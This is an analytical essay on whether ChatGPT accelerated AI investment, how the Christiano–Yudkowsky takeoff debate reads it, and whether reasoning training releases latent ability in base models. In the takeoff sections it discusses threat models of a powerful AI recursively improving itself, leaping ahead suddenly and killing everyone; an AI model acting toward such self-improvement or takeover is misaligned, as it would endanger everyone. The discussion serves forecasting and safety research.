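Large companies reacted to ChatGPT before anyone had measured how much it helped people work. In December 2022, within weeks of the launch, Google reportedly declared a "code red". Citing the New York Times, Kahn describes meetings in which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, redefined its AI strategy. The company planned to release 20 new AI products and demonstrate search with a chat interface within the year. It had held LaMDA back for fear of damaging its reputation, but now planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

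In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in OpenAI. On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and the next day Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot.

Search was the obvious market to compete for. Kahn reports that it brought Google $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, and that Google had over 90% of the market and Bing about 3%. At that rate, each percentage point of the market was worth more than $1.5 billion a year.

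### Where the money went

Investors put money into private companies such as OpenAI, while the largest technology companies increased their capital spending on data centres, chips and other equipment. The table shows both in billions of dollars.

The private investment figures come from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives the 2023 figure for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and puts it at nearly nine times the 2022 figure. The figures for 2021 and 2024 come from the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the next edition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 figure and the totals for all AI.

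The capital spending figures up to 2025 come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 figure combines forecasts by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*. The last column extends the 2020 to 2022 growth rate of about 28% a year, as a rough guide to what the companies might have spent anyway.

| Year | Private investment in generative AI | All private investment in AI | Capital spending, largest technology companies | Capital spending if 2020–22 growth had continued |
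|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Under 5 | 145.4 | 131 | – |
| 2022 | About 3 | 113.0 | 159 | – |
| 2023 | 25.2 | 104.3 | 154 | 204 |
| 2024 | 33.9 | 151.5 | 241 | 261 |
| 2025 | 170.9 | 344.7 | 416 | 334 |
| 2026 | Not yet published | Not yet published | 720–740 (forecast) | 427 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. The 2026 edition of the AI Index says generative AI investment grew by over 200% in 2025, but growth from the earlier 2024 figure of $33.9 billion would be about 400%. Stanford's data supplier has probably revised the 2024 figure upwards since, as it did with earlier totals. For capital spending in 2025, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg count of $359 billion for four companies, while Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives nearly $500 billion for five, including Oracle. Capital spending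 also includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Surprisingly, capital spending and total private investment in AI both fell slightly in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. According to the 2024 edition's figures, investment in generative AI rose by about $22 billion while investment in all other AI fell by about $30 billion. Investors seem to have mostly moved money towards chatbots and image generators rather than investing more overall. Higher interest rates could explain the fall in total investment, which might have been larger without ChatGPT.

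One deal also accounts for much of the rise. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* lists Microsoft's $10 billion investment among the year's largest. If the AI Index counted all of it in 2023, the other deals came to about $15 billion, still around five times the 2022 total. The number of newly funded generative AI companies grew less, from 56 to 99. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) notes that the data supplier identifies these companies partly by keywords. Startups had a strong incentive to use those keywords after ChatGPT, so some of the growth may be relabelling.

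Capital spending did not pass its earlier trend until 2025. That trend, 28% a year, is based on only two years of growth, during a pandemic that was good for technology companies. But 28% is not an unusual rate. Bloomberg put capital spending a decade ago at $31 billion, which implies growth of at least 26% a year up to 2022.

### Spending that was already under way

Microsoft had backed OpenAI long before ChatGPT. It announced a $1 billion investment in July 2019, took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, and later invested another $2 billion without disclosing it at the time. It had also built large computing clusters to train OpenAI's models.

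GPT-4, the model behind the Bing chatbot, finished training before ChatGPT came out, so Microsoft was almost certainly working with a much better model than ChatGPT's when it agreed to invest the $10 billion. ChatGPT may have affected the price or timing, but Microsoft had good reasons to invest more even without it.

Other investors were interested too. According to Kahn, the venture capital firm Sequoia had published a report in September 2022 saying that generative AI could create trillions of dollars in economic value. OpenAI was already raising a large funding round when it released ChatGPT, though the company says the timing was a coincidence. Its valuation rose from about $14 billion in 2021 to a reported $29 billion in January 2023, but during that period it also released the image generator DALL-E 2 and trained GPT-4.

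The four largest spenders also behaved very differently in 2023, although they had all seen ChatGPT. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* reports that Microsoft's capital spending rose by 45%, while Meta and Amazon's cloud division cut theirs. Google's spending didn't speed up noticeably until more than a year after its code red. This suggests that Microsoft's early start owed a lot to its partnership with OpenAI, which was over three years old. Google, Meta and Amazon may still have been responding to ChatGPT, since data centres are slow to plan and build.

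Google's reaction is the best evidence that ChatGPT changed something. The company's researchers had been working with LaMDA since at least 2021, so they can't have learned much from ChatGPT about what language models could do. But Google did learn that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, and that a rival was willing to offer one. Its own model had hardly changed, and it declared the code red in response to this new information about demand and competition.

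People in the industry also date the boom from different releases. John Dinsdale of the market researcher Synergy, quoted in CIO Dive, says growth has been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch, when "AI fever took hold". Epoch AI measures growth of 70% a year from the release of GPT-4. The two releases were only 15 weeks apart, so yearly or even quarterly spending figures can't separate their effects.

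### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka and Christiano, who disagreed about why ChatGPT had succeeded, also disagreed about how much investment it had caused. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano called that unreasonable, arguing that too many other things had influenced investment for one product to deserve so much of the credit.

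Habryka based his estimate on a guess that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside organisations like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total varied by around 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That half would be $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of it.

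Much of the disagreement disappeared at this point, because Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of Habryka's total, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He also corrected his own objection. If many independent causes affect investment, their variances add up, and the effects themselves do not. A hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion up or down would together produce a typical variation of

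√(100 × 10²) = 100

or $100 billion, far less than the $1,000 billion one gets by adding the effects. There is room for many causes as large as the one Habryka proposed.

They still disagreed about the money's effect. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have meant a delay of 1 to 4 weeks in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that this gave each dollar three to five times the effect. He also gave some weight to the possibility that the race between companies would matter enormously.

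A simple model shows that these assumptions account for most of the difference. Suppose spending grows by a fraction g each year, and an event permanently raises it by a fraction f. Spending then reaches any given level earlier by

t = ln(1 + f) / ln(1 + g)

years. If g is 70%, the growth rate that Epoch AI later measured, an increase of 2% to 5% brings spending forward by about 2 to 5 weeks. With Habryka's multiplier, $10 billion counts as $30 billion to $50 billion, or 6% to 25% of the total, and the shift is about 6 to 22 weeks. These ranges are close to the two men's own estimates. AGI itself would move by less, since it also depends on ideas and skilled people, and a boost that lasted only a year would matter much less than a permanent one. Christiano put the effect of a one-year increase of 2% to 5% at under a week.

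By 2026, we can check some of these guesses. Habryka's guess of $100 billion for new companies was close to the AI Index's current figure of $104 billion in private investment for 2023. The largest technology companies' capital spending that year was $154 billion, which includes some spending unrelated to AI but excludes researchers' salaries. His total was therefore reasonable, and the true figure was probably in the lower half of his range.

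Habryka's $10 billion estimate now looks small. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend that much every five days in 2026. Over 2025 and 2026, their capital spending is on course to exceed its earlier trend by about $385 billion. If ChatGPT caused even 3% of that excess, or about $12 billion, the estimate was too low.

But the excess came more than two years after the November 2022 launch, and by then companies had reasons to spend beyond their surprise at ChatGPT, including the need to build data centres for paying customers. OpenAI had forecast just over $1 billion of revenue for 2024, according to Kahn. By early 2026 its revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion, according to Stanford HAI.

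Not all of that spending goes towards AGI, either. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably isn't used for frontier AI, the most advanced models. Habryka's multiplier applied only to the money that ChatGPT attracted, and nobody can separate that money from the total.

The estimates in weeks cannot be checked, because each is the difference between the date AGI arrives and the date it would have arrived without ChatGPT, and the second date can never be observed.

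### How a perceived jump becomes a real one

ChatGPT was little more capable than text-davinci-003, but it could speed up later progress because companies set their budgets by what they believe about AI. Those beliefs can change much faster than the models do.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company spends $1 billion a year on AI for every point of ability it thinks language models have. The models' real ability is 10 points, but the company's managers have hardly used them and would guess 4. Then the managers try a free chatbot and raise their estimate to 9. The company's AI budget rises from $4 billion to $9 billion a year, although the models have not improved. If every extra $5 billion adds one point of ability, the managers' higher estimate makes models one point better a year later than they would otherwise have been.

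The delay can be long, as Google's slow increase in capital spending shows, and spending doesn't always produce computing power on schedule. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut $5 billion from its 2026 plans because outside capacity arrived late.

OpenAI depended on investors' beliefs more than most companies. In 2022 it expected to spend about $545 million, many times its revenue, including $416 million on computing and data. According to Stanford HAI, its computing alone cost $16.3 billion in 2025, about forty times the 2022 figure for computing and data. Revenue could not have covered that growth in the early years, so much of the money for better models had to come from investors who expected the models to be valuable. Microsoft could easily afford to invest on that expectation, because its whole $13 billion commitment was about 15% of one year's pre-tax profit.

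Christiano expected GPT-4 to close the gap between perception and reality soon anyway, which would make the effect much smaller. In the made-up example, if GPT-4 would have persuaded the same managers 15 weeks later, ChatGPT adds $5 billion a year for only those 15 weeks, or about $1.4 billion, which buys 0.3 points of ability.

If GPT-4 would have set off the same race, ChatGPT started it at most 15 weeks early, and AGI should arrive early by less than that, since some of the spending was already under way. Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks is well within that limit. The top of Habryka's range exceeds it, and the rest of his range requires AGI to move by more than half as much as the start of the race did. His estimate makes more sense if, without ChatGPT, the race might have started much later or been smaller.

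OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that early testers were unsure what to talk to it about, and that he had doubted it would work. If OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers, the public might have ignored it, as they had ignored text-davinci-003.

Investors and rivals, however, could have learned about GPT-4 without hearing of it from the public. Microsoft already had it and was putting it into a search engine that would have alarmed Google even without ChatGPT. Anthropic also had a chat assistant ready. Some company would probably have released a good free chatbot during 2023, so the race would more plausibly have been delayed by several months than by several years. If so, ChatGPT determined when the race began and which company led it, but had much less effect on how much the industry was spending by 2026.

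## How the two sides of the takeoff debate read ChatGPT

Christiano and Habryka's argument over a few weeks of progress is part of an older dispute about how AI will become powerful. Christiano defends continuous takeoff, the view that AI's power and effects will grow along a predictable curve. Yudkowsky defends discontinuous takeoff, the view that AI will jump well ahead of the earlier trend. Both described their expectations before ChatGPT existed.

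### What each side said beforehand

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as large an effect. His reason was that developers want useful systems, so they will make valuable improvements as soon as they can.

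Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. MIRI (2021), the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript that November, a year before ChatGPT's release. In it, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree sharply about the economy. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until a very powerful AI abruptly killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep weaker systems from changing much, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes years. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any such disaster, and imagined trillions of dollars going into AI research.

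Yudkowsky also denied that a system with 95% of the necessary technology should have even 10% of the effect. He said that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has but have built no spaceships, and took this as evidence that in designing minds you can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". He compared powerful AI to an electrical device that starts working once someone attaches the plug, then withdrew this as a "facile bad analogy". He preferred an example very close to the missing-piece argument, in which an AI system works only after its builders hear about batch normalization, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network during training.

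Christiano agreed that such jumps happen all the time to individual projects, but not to the best systems, whose builders have already made the easy improvements. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the debate, illustrates his position with a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it does, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. Christiano argues that a company that cares about profit doesn't forget its sales department for years.

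OpenAI between 2020 and 2022 looks rather like that company, but it had not forgotten about tuning. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that a 2017 prototype of RLHF for language models used an older kind of network and did not look promising enough to scale up. His colleagues finished a working version in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, and OpenAI's customers could try an instruction-following GPT-3 seven months after the original went on sale. The free chat page came almost two years after that, so it is a better example of a forgotten sales department than tuning is.

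In a later conversation with Cotra, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about why GPT-3 had so few applications. Yudkowsky said it was "not quite right and not quite complete", like a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is therefore almost worthless. Christiano thought it mattered far more that GPT-3 was "still really dumb". Both were partly right. Tuning GPT-3 made people strongly prefer its answers, which supports Yudkowsky, although he did not name instruction tuning as the missing part. ChatGPT also had a much better base model, which supports Christiano.

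### Ability, usefulness, use and awareness

People who argue about whether ChatGPT was a jump often mean different things, which can be a jump in ability, usefulness, use or awareness. Ability is what a model can do when a skilled user gets the best out of it. Usefulness is what an ordinary person gets from it with ordinary effort. Use is how many people work with it and how much, and awareness is what people believe it can do.

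| | What happened | What Christiano's view predicts | What Yudkowsky's view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Rose a lot from 2020 to 2022, but little at ChatGPT's launch | Fairly smooth growth, faster where spending rises | Possibly smooth for years, then a leap |
| Usefulness | Rose with tuning and again with better base models | Smooth growth, in steps that depend on release dates | Thresholds, below which a nearly complete system may be worth little |
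| Use | Leapt within days of the launch | Gradual spread through many industries | Slow where regulation is strict, with jumps possible elsewhere |
| Awareness | Leapt within weeks | Widespread alarm well before AI is very powerful | Sudden reactions, often not sensible ones |

On the continuous reading, the models' ability rose steadily while public awareness of it jumped. A year before ChatGPT, Christiano had described how this could happen. He expected usefulness to rise smoothly, in steps whose size would depend on companies' fairly arbitrary release dates. Suppose, for illustration, that models become twice as useful every year. A customer who tries each month's version sees steps of about 6%. Someone who tries GPT-3 in June 2020 and then nothing until ChatGPT sees a single step of about 450%, although the models improved at the same rate for both.

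This explains the public's surprise well, but nobody has measured ability closely enough to say that it rose "steadily." OpenAI's customers saw only a handful of models between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, too few to distinguish a smooth curve from two or three steps. Ability may even have jumped earlier, with GPT-3. In the comments on the 2021 transcript, Matthew Barnett plotted scores on a standard test of text prediction and judged GPT-3 to be one or two years ahead of the trend. Yet Gwern Branwen recalled in the same discussion that OpenAI had released the GPT-3 paper without even a tweet, and that many early readers found it disappointing. The sharp rise in ability in 2020 hardly changed public awareness, which jumped in November 2022 even though ability had barely changed that week.

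Yudkowsky's account of how people become aware of AI progress holds up well. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would usually come before an impressive one, but said this could be irrelevant if the worse one didn't provide "the exciting result which led to a boardroom decision" to invest heavily. He also pointed out that people don't read a news story a tenth the size of September 11 a year before the attacks. Text-davinci-003 was nearly as good as ChatGPT and came out two days earlier, but it was ChatGPT that led Google to declare its code red.

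Christiano can also claim some credit. His essay predicted that people would probably be "freaking out" before AI became incredibly powerful, and a rather weak chatbot was enough to alarm some of the world's largest companies. Yudkowsky objected that alarm doesn't have to produce a sensible response, citing the slow expansion of vaccine production during Covid.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a bet about the adoption of Codex, the model behind GitHub Copilot. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. Copilot grew from about 400,000 subscribers in July 2022 to 1.3 million in January 2024, or about 2.2 times a year. At $10 a month, 400,000 subscriptions would bring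 in $48 million a year, well above Christiano's starting level, though many of those subscribers were still on a free trial. The growth rate is close to his guess, but the number of paying customers probably grew faster.

Chat assistants grew much faster than that. OpenAI's revenue rose roughly sixfold each year, from a projected $30 million in 2022 to a rate of about $25 billion a year in early 2026. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated product such as Codex or romantic chatbots. ChatGPT was also lightly regulated, which counts in his favour, although he never made the bet.

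Whether the growth should surprise Christiano depends on which costs are counted. He said he would be surprised if some amount of research spending produced something worth far more than it cost, though he would accept a factor of ten for a case picked because it succeeded. OpenAI as a whole stays within that limit, since its computing alone cost $16.3 billion in 2025. Instruction tuning by itself may far exceed it, because tuning GPT-3 cost a fraction of what training it had cost, and any product worth billions that depended on tuning would be worth far more than that. But the tuning was worth so much only because OpenAI had already paid for the base model. If a share of the base model's cost is included, the growth looks like an ordinary return on a large investment rather than a discontinuity.

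### What AI revenue says about takeoff

After ChatGPT's release, Christiano tried to use the spread of language models as evidence about which view was right. On the continuous view, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year shortly before growth becomes explosive, while on the discontinuous view they could be earning almost anything. For the latter, he suggested a range from $10 million, for something like ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, with each factor of ten equally likely.

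That range contains six factors of ten. If the discontinuous view is right, the chance that revenue reaches R dollars a year before takeoff is the share of the range above R. If the continuous view is right, revenue is almost certain to get there. Reaching R without a takeoff therefore favours the continuous view by

ratio = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

to 1. Christiano guessed that revenue from large, general models would be about $1 billion in 2023. That uses up two of the six factors of ten, or a third of the range, and favours his view by 3 to 2. At $100 billion, two thirds of the range is gone and the ratio is 3 to 1.

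In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $44 billion a year. That covers 61% of the range and favours the continuous view by about 2.5 to 1. The total for all companies is larger, so the ratio should be somewhat higher. Someone who began by giving each view a 50% chance would now give the discontinuous one 28%, and someone who began by giving it 90% would now give it 78%. In a 2025 discussion, a researcher who expects a fairly gradual takeoff independently estimated that the enormous investment in AI favours that view by about 2 to 1, and also noted that this should hardly move someone already very confident.

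The result depends heavily on the range, as this table shows.

| Range under the discontinuous view | At $1 billion | At $44 billion | At $100 billion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion (Christiano's) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| $10 billion to $10 trillion | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

A researcher who expected a fast takeoff objected that his view made no prediction about revenue. Nobody faults the law of conservation of energy, he said, for not predicting how quickly tritium decays. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think weaker systems won't transform the world first, so some level of revenue has to count against their view. The critic then made a better point, that translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion a year and tourists were already using bad machine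 translation in the 1990s. Hardly anyone would have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion, so reaching $1 billion is weak evidence. Someone who accepts this should use a range like the one in the last row, where today's revenue barely matters.

Christiano replied that it had not been obvious that a model trained to imitate text could handle customer support, write marketing copy and help programmers. He was right, and this is a good reason to take language models more seriously, but it is weaker evidence about whether a later system could still leap ahead of them.

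The calculation also uses only the level of revenue, so $44 billion counts the same whether it arrived gradually or overnight. No revenue figure could ever favour the discontinuous view, as Christiano accepts. He compared that view to the belief that the world will end at a random moment before some date, which becomes less likely every day the world survives.

A different test has favoured Yudkowsky. In the comments on their 2021 conversation, he proposed that huge increases in world output would be an early sign that Christiano was right, and quick success at the International Mathematical Olympiad a sign that he was right himself. He gave AI at least a 16% chance of being able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano started below 4% and moved to about 8%. World output has not surged, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The medal result favours Yudkowsky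 by at least 2 to 1, about as much as revenue favours Christiano.

### What a chatbot cannot test

Yudkowsky's most confident claims are about much more powerful systems, such as an AI that can design its own successor. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a small difference in reactor design can greatly change the outcome. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction slowly dies out. If it is 1.001 times the size, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations.

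Instruction tuning made GPT-3 more useful once, but it did not start anything like a chain reaction. OpenAI's researchers still had to build a better base model to get to GPT-3.5. ChatGPT therefore supports the modest claim that a small addition can greatly increase usefulness, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will suddenly begin to improve itself.

ChatGPT's commercial success doesn't contradict Yudkowsky either. In 2021 he said that within ten years the world might have much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar industry of AI companions without being close to the end. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo asked whether GPT-3's shallow abilities counted against his view, and Yudkowsky conceded that they were "some evidence" for a view close to Christiano's. That was before ChatGPT, but he seems not to have changed his mind much since. On the website for their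 2025 book, he and Nate Soares still allow that any of a dozen factors could be the missing piece.

Christiano found this frustrating. If a view fits nearly any event before the end, its defenders can't claim that events have vindicated it, and he complained that Yudkowsky kept doing so with systems such as AlphaGo, which beat a human champion at Go in 2016. The complaint also applies to ChatGPT. Yudkowsky's view allows for a cheap addition with an outsized effect, but he did not predict that one would arrive in 2022 or that it would be instruction tuning.

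Some people on the discontinuous side now expect language models to level off and a different kind of AI to make the leap. In the 2025 discussion, one of them estimated that over 95% of researchers in AI safety treat language models as a smooth path to superhuman AI. The researcher who disagreed with him expects a fairly gradual takeoff. He gave a 3% chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 high-end chips, would reach superintelligence before any larger group and get there from an unimpressive system in under two weeks. But he gave about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden advance would bring at least two years' worth of progress.

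By Christiano's definition, there has been no takeoff yet, and another participant in the debate has used this against him. If world output first doubles in a single year in 2030, the four-year doubling that Christiano expects beforehand would have to begin in 2026, and there is no sign of that in the economy. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years are therefore predicting what Christiano would call a fast takeoff, even if chatbots improved smoothly along the way. Low growth after ChatGPT doesn't refute Christiano, since he can still expect powerful AI to come later, but his view requires growth to accelerate first.

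### Whether hard-to-use models buy time

A developer worried about AI might avoid a public release that would show people how capable models already are. Christiano argued against this in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He expected that if developers avoided making models easier to use, people would underestimate them for longer. This would create an overhang, with progress slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once people noticed their mistake. He thought the later speedup would cancel most of the time gained.

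He also said he would much prefer that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because companies that are already spending heavily have less room to increase their spending suddenly. He expected most of the effective safety research to happen once researchers could study systems that were close to dangerous. If so, a year near the end is worth much more than a year at the beginning, and an overhang could give researchers more early years but fewer late ones.

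As an example of when this would matter, suppose models become dangerous at 10 points of ability, and a year of safety research is worth one unit before models reach 7 points and five units afterward.

| Case | Years to reach 7 points | Years from 7 to 10 | Models become dangerous | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers release easy-to-use models | 7 | 3 | Year 10 | 22 units |
| They hold back, and investors notice late | 10 | 1.5 | Year 11.5 | 17.5 units |
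| They hold back, and investors notice early | 7.5 | 3 | Year 10.5 | 22.5 units |
| They hold back, and progress never catches up | 10 | 3 | Year 13 | 25 units |

Christiano worries about the case where investors notice late. In that case, danger arrives a year and a half later than it otherwise would, but researchers get less done because the period near the end is so short. If investors notice early, holding back does no harm and helps only a little. The delay is most valuable if progress never catches up, which would require investors to keep ignoring an opportunity after it became obvious.

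ChatGPT is one of the early cases. Its abilities were modest, and Christiano thought GPT-4 would have closed the gap anyway. If he was right, keeping ChatGPT private would have created an overhang lasting months, which could not have gained much time or made later progress much more abrupt. His argument is much stronger against hiding the abilities of a nearly dangerous model for several years.

Habryka also favored delay because he worried that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race, and that regulation would be much harder to pass with both Google and Microsoft committed to that race. Another participant in the same discussion thought the shock might help, because people who had seen sudden progress in chatbots and image generators would be more willing to support regulation. Either effect could matter more than a few weeks of research time. Christiano also remarked that so little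 work on reducing AI risk was happening each week in 2018 that alerting the public a week earlier did little harm. For the same reason, an extra week before the public noticed would have helped little in those years, unless people had used it to prepare.

The rise in capital spending after ChatGPT gives Christiano's mechanism some support, since it is roughly what one would expect if people had underestimated AI and then corrected the mistake. But nobody can observe how steep the rise would have been if the public had found out a year or two later.

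## Reasoning training: a second release of latent ability?

If instruction tuning left some of a base model's latent ability unused, another inexpensive round of training might release more of it. The best candidate is the training that produces reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) was among the first of these models. DeepSeek-R1 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first model with downloadable weights to match o1.

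### Rewarding right answers

Developers start with problems whose answers software can check, such as maths problems with known results or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model attempts each problem several times and writes out its working. The reward for each attempt is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write or rank the working. DeepSeek showed that this works even on a base model with no instruction tuning.

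A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO therefore depends on the model already solving a problem occasionally, which is a reason to expect it to release ability rather than create it.

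### Counting many attempts

Benchmarks usually report how often a single attempt is right. To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers count the problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, a measure called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that finds an answer 5% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of finding it at least once in 64 attempts.

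Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 3% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 50%, because the base model usually solves both problems and the trained model never solves the second.

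In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, solved as its training went on. The first test uses competition problems like those in the training data, and the second is MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

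| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training made the model far more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts hardly changed and eventually fell. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and in programming. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

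Some of those successes could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems. Of the seven AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, five had at least one solution with sound reasoning and one was ambiguous. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

A person with a maths problem can't use the base model's 69%, because they would have to recognise the right answer among 256 attempts. For them, the rise in first-attempt accuracy from 10% to 28% makes the model more useful. But the trained model still solved less than half as many problems on its first attempt as the base model could solve in 256, so this training left a lot of latent capability unused.

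### Small datasets and better sampling

In 2025, the s1 and LIMO projects fine-tuned models on about a thousand worked solutions or fewer instead of using reinforcement learning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite LIMO and the earlier LIMA study as evidence that adapting a model to a complex task takes very little data. A thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics, so most of the knowledge needed must already have been in the models.

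Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* also argues that later training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has, but it warns against concluding that a small dataset is enough, because more and better data still brings large gains in difficult skills.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can also add ability. Yue and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Results from small datasets are therefore better evidence that fine-tuning needs little data than that the base model could already solve the problems.

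Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoided this difficulty by leaving the model's weights alone and changing only how software picks its answers. They aimed to sample whole answers in proportion to p⁴, where p is the probability the base model gives the whole answer. An answer twice as probable as another then becomes 16 times as likely to be chosen.

This differs from the usual way of making a model less random, which favours probable tokens one at a time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one possible answer begins with A and has a probability of 40%, while two begin with B and have probabilities of 30% each. Sharpening only the first choice picks B 84% of the time, because 0.6⁴ is much larger than 0.4⁴. Sharpening whole answers picks A 61% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is larger than 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴. The second method can avoid a probable first step that leads only to less probable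 answers.

There are too many possible answers to list, so the software approximates this by rewriting. It builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. It does this ten times per block.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) |
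|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| Less random, token by token | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 |

On MATH-500, the new sampling method recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but reducing randomness alone recovered 67%. Much of what training seemed to add was a less random choice of tokens. The method uses about 8.8 times as many tokens per answer, so it is better as a test of what the base model can do than as a replacement for training. A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), reports that rewriting from points where the next token is uncertain draws out more of this ability.

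### Where sampling stops working

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried Karan and Du's method on harder problems. They tested a newer base model with 4 billion weights on 120 AIME problems. The base model solved 10.0% on a single attempt, and its trained version solved 19.3%. The sampling gave the base model no consistent gain on these problems. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% of the gain from training, partly because Zhang and colleagues compared it with a base model whose randomness they had already reduced.

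They then combined the two models. The base model wrote the solutions, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token instead. This hybrid solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

Making the base model begin its answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%, which is over a third of the gain from training. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

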